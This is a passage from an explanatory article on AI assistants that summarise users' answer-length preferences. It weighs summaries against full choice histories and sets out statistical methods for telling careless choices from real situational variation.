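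The trained writer's summaries led to 12.4% better predictions than the full history on average, and they were about 74% shorter. They were also 13.4% better than the summaries the same writer produced before training, so those earlier summaries must have been about as useful as the full history. As in Nam and colleagues' work, the advantage appeared only after training.

Gemini 1.0 Pro reached 94% on this task when the researchers trained it on the task directly, but it then failed completely at other tasks. The high score suggests that the histories contained much more than the untrained reader could extract, though part of the score may come from the trained model learning how the wrong options tend to differ from the right one. The summary writer's training generalised much better. Its summaries beat those of the untrained writer in 16 of 19 tests on tasks or datasets it had not trained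 on.

### Shorter prompts and new topics

A summary is usually much shorter than a history, and long prompts can confuse a model. This may be why the four choices of over 3,000 tokens made the smallest Llama model's answers worse. But shortening alone did little elsewhere. When Chen and colleagues paired an untrained writer with an untrained reader, the writer reduced the prompt on explanations from about 3,175 tokens to 536, and accuracy stayed at 56%. In *APeB*, expanding the history from 60 to 240 records lowered two models' scores by less than a point.

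In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the trained writer replaced about 105 tokens of users' demographic details with a summary of about 188 tokens. An untrained reader's accuracy rose from 58.3% with the details to 60.4% with the summary. Because the summary was longer than the details, brevity can't explain this small gain.

A change of topic had a larger effect. Nam and colleagues trained the readers on users who preferred cats or dogs, then tested them on users who preferred birds or rabbits. The new users' histories were also about birds and rabbits.

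| Information about the user | Cats or dogs | Birds or rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice history | 100% | 72.5% |
| Summary from an untrained writer | 96.2% | 85.8% |
| Summary from a trained writer | 99.8% | 93.7% |

The histories contained no choice errors, since a reader given the true preference predicted every choice correctly. Yet on the new animals, even an untrained writer's summary beat the history by 13 points. The reader had apparently learned to handle histories about cats and dogs specifically, whereas a sentence stating a preference looks much the same for any animal. In ordinary use, new requests often concern topics absent from the history, so a summary could easily have an advantage unrelated to noise.

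### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these results comes from a test that varied both the share of wrong choices and whether the reader model saw the full history or a summary. Such a test could flip the recorded choice in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 45% of the pairs in each history, then give the model either the altered history or a summary written from it. The held-out choices would stay unchanged.

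The noise explanation predicts that the summary's advantage will grow as researchers flip more choices. Suppose a history contains 25 choices about one preference, and the summary states the majority. The table compares this summary with two poor ways of using the raw history. One copies the most similar past choice, and the other ignores which answers the person chose, so it guesses.

| Choices flipped | 0% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
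|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary that states the majority | 100% | over 99.9% | 98% | 69% |
| History, reader copies one choice | 100% | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Summary's lead over this reader | 0 | 20 | 28 | 14 |
| History, reader ignores the labels | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Summary's lead over this reader | 50 | 50 | 48 | 19 |

For the reader that copies, the summary has no advantage over the full history until the history contains errors. The advantage grows as errors become more frequent, then shrinks as the choices become nearly random. For the reader that ignores the labels, the summary's advantage is largest when there are no errors. Some reward models behaved much like this second reader in the label-reversal test, so a summary could help them without removing any noise.

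Both leads assume that the writer counts correctly. If the writer records flipped choices as exceptions, as models did with the number puzzles, the summary could do worse than a good reader of the full history as flips increase.

Two more prompts would test the effect of length. One is a random sample of the history about as long as the summary, a control that Wu and colleagues used. The other is the summary padded with irrelevant text to the length of the history. Researchers could also divide the held-out choices into familiar and new topics, have the same model write and read the summary, and test summaries from a writer both before and after training.

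| Why the summary might do better | What the experiment would show |
|---|---|
| It averages out choice errors | No lead without flipped choices, then a growing lead until the flips approach half |
| It makes the prompt shorter | A similar lead at every share of flips, which disappears when irrelevant text is added |
| It applies to new topics | A lead on new topics even without flips, and little or none on familiar ones |
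| The writer is stronger than the reader | No lead when the same model does both |
| The writer has had training | No lead before training, and a smaller one for people unlike those in the training data |

Several of these could be true at once, and the experiment would show how much each contributes. It would need far more data than the 500 sessions in *APeB*. If accuracy is around 65%, researchers would need about 2,900 independent held-out choices in each of the four conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point increase in the summary's lead between two levels of noise. Using the same choices in every condition would reduce this number, but taking many choices from each person would increase it.

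With real people, the level called 0% would already contain their own errors. If a person errs with probability e and the researchers flip a share f of the choices, the total error rate is

e(1 − f) + (1 − e)f

For someone with an error rate e of 0.20, flipping 20% of the choices raises the total error rate only to 0.32. A summary might therefore already outperform the full history when no choices are flipped, because the person's own choices contain errors. Simulated users would allow a test with no errors at all, and repeated choices could provide an estimate of e for real users.

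Reversing choices at random imitates errors but not preferences that depend on the situation. A second version of the experiment could reverse the same number of choices, all in one kind of situation. Suppose a simulated person prefers short answers and the researchers reverse 12 of 40 choices. If they pick the 12 at random, "prefers short answers" is still the right summary. If they reverse 12 choices about leisure, and reverse the held-out leisure choices to match, that summary will be wrong about leisure, and a good reader of the full history could make better predictions than the summary allows. A summary writer that produces the same sentence in both versions is discarding real variation along with the errors.

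## Telling error from real variation, and writing a summary that records it

Researchers who simulate a person know which choices they reversed, but a summary writer with a real person's history has to work out which choices were slips. The writer can offer the person some of the choices again, split the history by situation and by date, check whether a split improves predictions of held-out choices, and ask the person when the record is unclear.

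### Repeating some of the choices

Users A and B each chose the long answer 12 times in 40. Before looking for reasons, it helps to know how many of those 12 choices could be errors. Suppose A sees some of the same pairs again in the same kind of situation. If A makes the same choice 58% of the time, the error rate e is 0.30, and errors around a steady preference for short answers explain all 12. If A makes the same choice 82% of the time, e is only 0.10, and errors alone would produce about four.

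Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, give a formula that removes this error from a split. For two options it is

corrected share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

With an error rate of 0.10, A's recorded 70% preference for the short answer is corrected to 0.60/0.80, or 75%. A would then want the short answer in 30 of the 40 cases and the long one in ten. Slips would turn three of the 30 into long answers and one of the ten into a short answer, which gives the recorded 28 and 12. Nine of A's 12 long answers therefore had a reason, but the formula can't be used to identify which nine. Telling 58% from 82% reliably takes about 30 repeats, which is a lot to ask of someone for one preference.

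Gordon and colleagues developed the formula to estimate how many people would really disagree with a program that labels online comments as toxic or not, once slips were set aside. Developers usually train and test such a program on the majority label from many people. A person's "primary label", in the researchers' terms, corresponds to a stable preference. They used about 100,000 repeated labels to estimate separate error rates for comments with different levels of disagreement. Where 55% to 60% of people had called a comment toxic, people changed their own label 29% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 0.18. Correcting for that rate raises a 60% majority to about 65%.

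A summary writer should group repeats in a similar way, because repeating only the easy choices would make the error rate look too low.

Most of the disagreement about toxic comments remained after the correction. One program scored 0.973 against the majority labels but only 0.726 against the estimated primary labels, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For ratings of adult content, the majority label matched 79.1% of individual labels before the correction and 79.5% after it, so hardly any of the disagreement was error.

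However, the method closed only 27% of the gap between accuracy measured on single labels and accuracy measured on people's usual answers. The researchers had a fairly good idea of the usual answer in 2,662 cases, where the same person had labelled the same comment at least three times.

It also removes every answer except a person's most frequent one. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a fact checker may judge the same article differently depending on which part they focus on, and that this is probably not a mistake. The method keeps differences between people but discards differences within one person, such as those between user B's work choices and leisure choices.

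Later work examined more closely whose disagreement to keep. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, replaced the majority vote with an explicit decision about whose labels should count. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, estimated a separate correct label for each group of people and a rate of careless answers for each person. In a simulation with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, their estimates of each person's carefulness had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes one correct label for everybody.

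A single person's situations can take the place of the groups. If the writer assumes one correct preference for all of B's choices, B's leisure choices look careless, but if the writer assumes one preference per situation, B looks fairly consistent. However, Ivey and colleagues' method requires the groups to be specified in advance and treats any variation within a group as error. It also overestimated disagreement when the groups almost always agreed. A summary writer would make the corresponding mistake by seeing a difference between A's work and leisure choices.

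### Splitting the history by situation

We can judge whether a split is worthwhile by measuring how well it predicts the choices. Each choice adds −log₂ p bits to the reader's loss, where p is the probability the reader gave that choice, so a confident mistake adds much more than a confident correct prediction. If the reader gives the short answer a probability of 70% every time, each short answer adds 0.51 bits and each long one adds 1.74, for a total of about 35.3 bits over all 40 choices.

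Recording a second rate takes additional bits. An estimate from n choices is accurate only to within roughly 1/√n, so only about √n values are worth distinguishing, and stating one of them takes ½ log₂ n bits. For 40 choices this is about 2.7 bits.

| | One rate for all choices | Separate rates for work and leisure | Bits saved | Cost of the extra rate | Worth splitting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
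| User A | 35.3 bits | 35.2 bits | about 0.1 | 2.7 bits | No |
| User B | 35.3 bits | 18.6 bits | about 17 | 2.7 bits | Yes |

The split also raises the accuracy of predicting B's choices from 70% to 87.5%. For A, accuracy stays at 70%, because A chooses short answers more often both at work and at leisure.

These figures make the split look better than it is, because the same choices are used to set the rates and to test them. A fairer test is to predict each choice from the other 39, adding half a choice to each side of every count so that no probability is zero. B's total then falls from 36.7 bits with one rate to 21.8 with two. A's rises from 36.7 to 38.1, so separate rates make predictions about A slightly worse.

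### Why trying many splits finds false ones

Work and leisure are only one way to divide a history. *CUPID* (2025) tests whether models can infer conditional preferences from past conversations. It ties each preference to something in the user's surroundings, such as a person, place, tool or activity. A summary writer could also try dividing the history by time of day, day of the week, device or topic.

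As with attributes, some splits will fit by accident. If the writer tries 20 splits unrelated to A's preferences, each dividing the 40 choices in half, any one split has about an 8% chance of saving more than 2.7 bits. If the splits are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one will save that much. The summary might then wrongly say that A prefers short answers in the morning.

The writer can guard against this by also counting the bits needed to identify the chosen split. Picking one of 20 splits takes log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, which raises the total that a split must save to 7.0 bits. The chance that any of the 20 meaningless splits passes then drops to about 2.5%, while B's saving of 17 bits still passes easily.

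Shuffling the labels serves the same purpose without a formula. The writer keeps the 40 requests as they are, randomly reassigns the 28 short and 12 long choices among them, searches all the splits again and records the largest saving. After a thousand shuffles, the writer accepts a split of the real history only if it saves more than the best split from at least 95% of the shuffles. If the requests are split into work and leisure, a shuffle would match B's 24 short answers at work only about once in 160,000 tries. A's 18 out of 25 is as close to 70% as a whole number allows, so no shuffle could make that split save less.

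Shuffling assumes that the choices are independent. If someone made ten careless choices one evening when they were tired, the writer should shuffle whole days rather than single choices, or those ten may look like a real preference.

Held-out choices are the other safeguard, but only if they stay out of the search. A writer might find the best split in 30 choices and test it once on the other ten. If it instead tries all 20 splits on those ten and keeps the best one, the ten no longer provide an independent test.

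### Splitting by date

The same test works for a change of preference. The person who took a new job chose 16 short answers out of 20 before it and five long ones in a row after it. Encoding these choices takes 23.6 bits with one rate and 14.4 with separate rates before and after the job, which saves 9.1 bits. The extra rate adds 2.3 bits, and if the writer has to search for the date among 24 possible ones, that adds another 4.6. The total of 6.9 is still less than the saving, so the summary should report a change.

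However, dates and situations are easy to confuse. In the earlier example of updating a summary, user B's first 20 choices were all about work, and 19 of them were for short answers. The next 20 were mostly about leisure, and nine were for short answers. Splitting the choices by date saves 9.7 bits, which is enough to pass even after the penalty for the search. B had only started using the assistant at home, but the split makes it look as if B's preferences changed.

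Testing each split inside the other shows which one matters. Once the writer has separated work from leisure, splitting by date saves only 0.3 more bits. If the writer splits by date first, separating work from leisure in the second half saves 7.3 more bits. The summary should therefore mention the situation and leave out the date.

### Adapting to a change without forgetting everything

In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) describe a system that responds to changes in a person's taste as they happen. It picks one of four answers written by language models, shows it to the person and learns from their rating, but it doesn't write summaries. In many systems of this kind, the estimated uncertainty about a feature of the answers shrinks with every rating and never grows. When the person's taste changes, these systems keep choosing the kind of answer the person used to prefer.

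PEARL keeps a running average of how wrong its predictions for each person have been:

new average = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error

If the latest error is larger than the old average, the system increases its uncertainty about the features of the answer it has just shown, but not about other features. Someone who switches from concise to detailed answers probably still wants the facts to be right, so the system doesn't need to relearn that preference.

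A single slip can also trigger this mechanism. Suppose the errors are usually about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one careless rating produces an error of 0.6. The average jumps to 0.45, then falls to 0.21 and 0.13 after two ordinary ratings. After a real change, the large errors would continue. PEARL therefore doesn't need to classify a large error immediately as a slip or a real change. It becomes more likely to try other answers for a while, which does little harm if the error was only a slip.

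Such surprises occurred in about 40% of interactions, so a summary writer that treated each one as a new preference would rewrite its summary frequently.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested the system on ratings from 1,500 people. To simulate change, they chose a share of these people at random and inverted all their ratings, so that each person's favourite answer became their least favourite. The table shows the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they inverted the ratings of half the people and ran ten passes over the same interactions.

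| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| PEARL without the step that restores uncertainty | 0.616 |
| Always shows the answer with the highest predicted rating | 0.601 |
| Learns only from the latest 1,000 observations | 0.560 |
| Picks at random | 0.542 |
| Never updates after the change | 0.541 |

Discarding all older observations was worse than keeping them, even though half of the people had changed completely. A summary writer who read only recent choices would likewise throw away preferences that are still correct.

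But people don't rate the same answers ten times. After a single pass, PEARL was not reliably better than the method that always shows the highest-rated answer, and when only a quarter of the people had changed, it was 1.3 points worse. Inverting the ratings also reverses everything a person likes, whereas the system was designed for people who change in one respect. So the experiment supports selective forgetting after a large change and much repetition, but doesn't show that the system can quickly tell one person's slip from a real change.

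### Asking the person

Suppose user B has made only ten choices so far, picking the short answer in all six about work and the long answer in three of the four about leisure. Using separate rates for work and leisure saves 5.6 bits, but the extra rate takes 1.7 bits and specifying one of 20 possible splits adds 4.3. The total of 6.0 bits is slightly more than the saving, so the evidence is not quite enough to justify separate rates.

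The writer could wait for more choices or ask B, "Would you like longer answers when you're reading for interest?" If people answer such questions correctly nine times out of ten, a yes raises the odds ninefold, which is 3.2 bits of evidence and settles the matter. B's answer may also show whether B wants the assistant to act on the habit, which can't be learned from the choices.

Waiting doesn't help if B does all leisure reading on a phone, because B's choice of long answers could be due to the phone or to the leisure reading. The app could show B a short and a long answer to a work question on the phone. If B never asks a work question there, the writer has to ask B.

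### What the summary should record

The checks are useful only if the summary records their results. The table shows what happens if the reader model treats a statement without a frequency, such as "prefers short answers", as 95% reliable.

| What the summary says about B | Probability the reader gives the favoured answer | Correct predictions out of 40 | Bits for the 40 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
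| Nothing | 50% | about 20 | 40.0 |
| Prefers short answers | 95% | 28 | 53.9 |
| Picks short answers about 7 times in 10 | 70% | 28 | 35.3 |
| Prefers short answers at work and long ones at leisure | 95% | 35 | 24.2 |
| Picks short answers at work (24 of 25) and long ones at leisure (11 of 15) | 96% at work, 73% at leisure | 35 | 18.6 |

With the plain statement, the reader predicts more choices correctly than by guessing, but is so overconfident that the predictions score worse than those made with no summary. Adding the frequency corrects the overconfidence without changing which option the reader predicts.

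Counts are better than percentages because a later update can add to them. If the summary records "19 of 20 at work" and there are five new short answers at work, the writer can change the count to "24 of 25" without rereading the old choices. The old summary doesn't cover leisure, so the new leisure choices don't contradict it.

Each way of recording variation has its own weakness.

| Format | What it keeps | How it can mislead |
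|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How often the preference holds | It doesn't say when the exceptions occur |
| Condition | When the preference changes | It may come from a false split, or the reader may not recognise the situation |
| Stated uncertainty, such as "based on four choices" | How far to trust a statement | The reader may ignore it or discount the statement too much |
| List of unexplained exceptions | Evidence that a later writer could use to find a condition | The reader may treat each slip as a preference |
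| Summary with a few retrieved choices | Details that the summary left out | The reader may copy one unusual choice |

Exceptions are probably more useful to the model that writes the summary than to the model that reads it. If A chose 12 long answers, nine for a reason and three by mistake, a list of all 12 would let the writer notice in a later update that, say, most concerned health. The app can store this list separately from the summary, so that the reader doesn't mistake the three slips for preferences.

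Retrieving similar past choices could protect B from an incomplete summary. If the summary contains only "prefers short answers", a reader that follows it will predict about 27% of leisure choices correctly. If the app adds three past leisure choices to each leisure request and the reader follows their majority instead, it will be correct about 65% of the time, compared with 73% if the summary includes the condition.

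There is little direct evidence about which format works best. None of the studies discussed so far compares the same preference summary with and without frequencies, or with and without a list of exceptions. The closest test of stated uncertainty is the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. Models that reasoned first made good use of a stated margin of error, but they were predicting numbers.

Zhang and colleagues tested retrieved choices and written summaries separately. On the Prism dataset, a model predicted 56.3% of choices correctly with no information about the person, 54.4% with one similar past choice and 56.5% with five. With plain summaries written by five models, it predicted 56.8% to 57.5% correctly. When a second model made the predictions, it got 57.8% to 58.4% right with the summaries, 56.2% with five retrieved choices and 55.9% with no information. On the Arena dataset, neither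 format was clearly better than no information. Summaries may be slightly better than a few retrieved choices, but the differences are close to the margin of error. The comparison didn't test whether combining a summary with choices retrieved for each request works better than using either alone.

For user B, a poor summary and a good one might look like this.

| Poor summary | Good summary |
|---|---|
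| Prefers short, direct answers and has little interest in background. | For work tasks, picks the short answer (24 of 25 choices). For leisure reading, usually picks the long answer (11 of 15). The reason for the four short leisure choices is unknown. If it isn't clear whether a request is for work or leisure, the short answer is the better guess (28 of 40 overall). No evidence yet about other situations, such as studying. |

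The good summary is several times as long but still far shorter than 40 pairs of answers. For user A, one sentence is enough: "Picks the short answer about 7 times in 10, both at work and at leisure; the reason for the exceptions is unknown."

A condition helps only if the reader model follows it. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models hold back a remembered preference when writing to third parties in situations where social or institutional norms make it inappropriate. Even leading models struggled. The models that followed preferences most faithfully were also the most likely to apply them where they didn't belong, and neither reasoning nor instructions to be selective fully solved the problem. A model with this tendency might read "picks the long answer for leisure reading" and still write B a long answer at work.

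Developers can check for this by swapping the condition, so that the summary describes B as preferring long answers at work and short ones at leisure. A reader model that follows the condition should reverse its predictions in both settings. If its predictions hardly change, switching to a different reader model would help more than rewording the summary.
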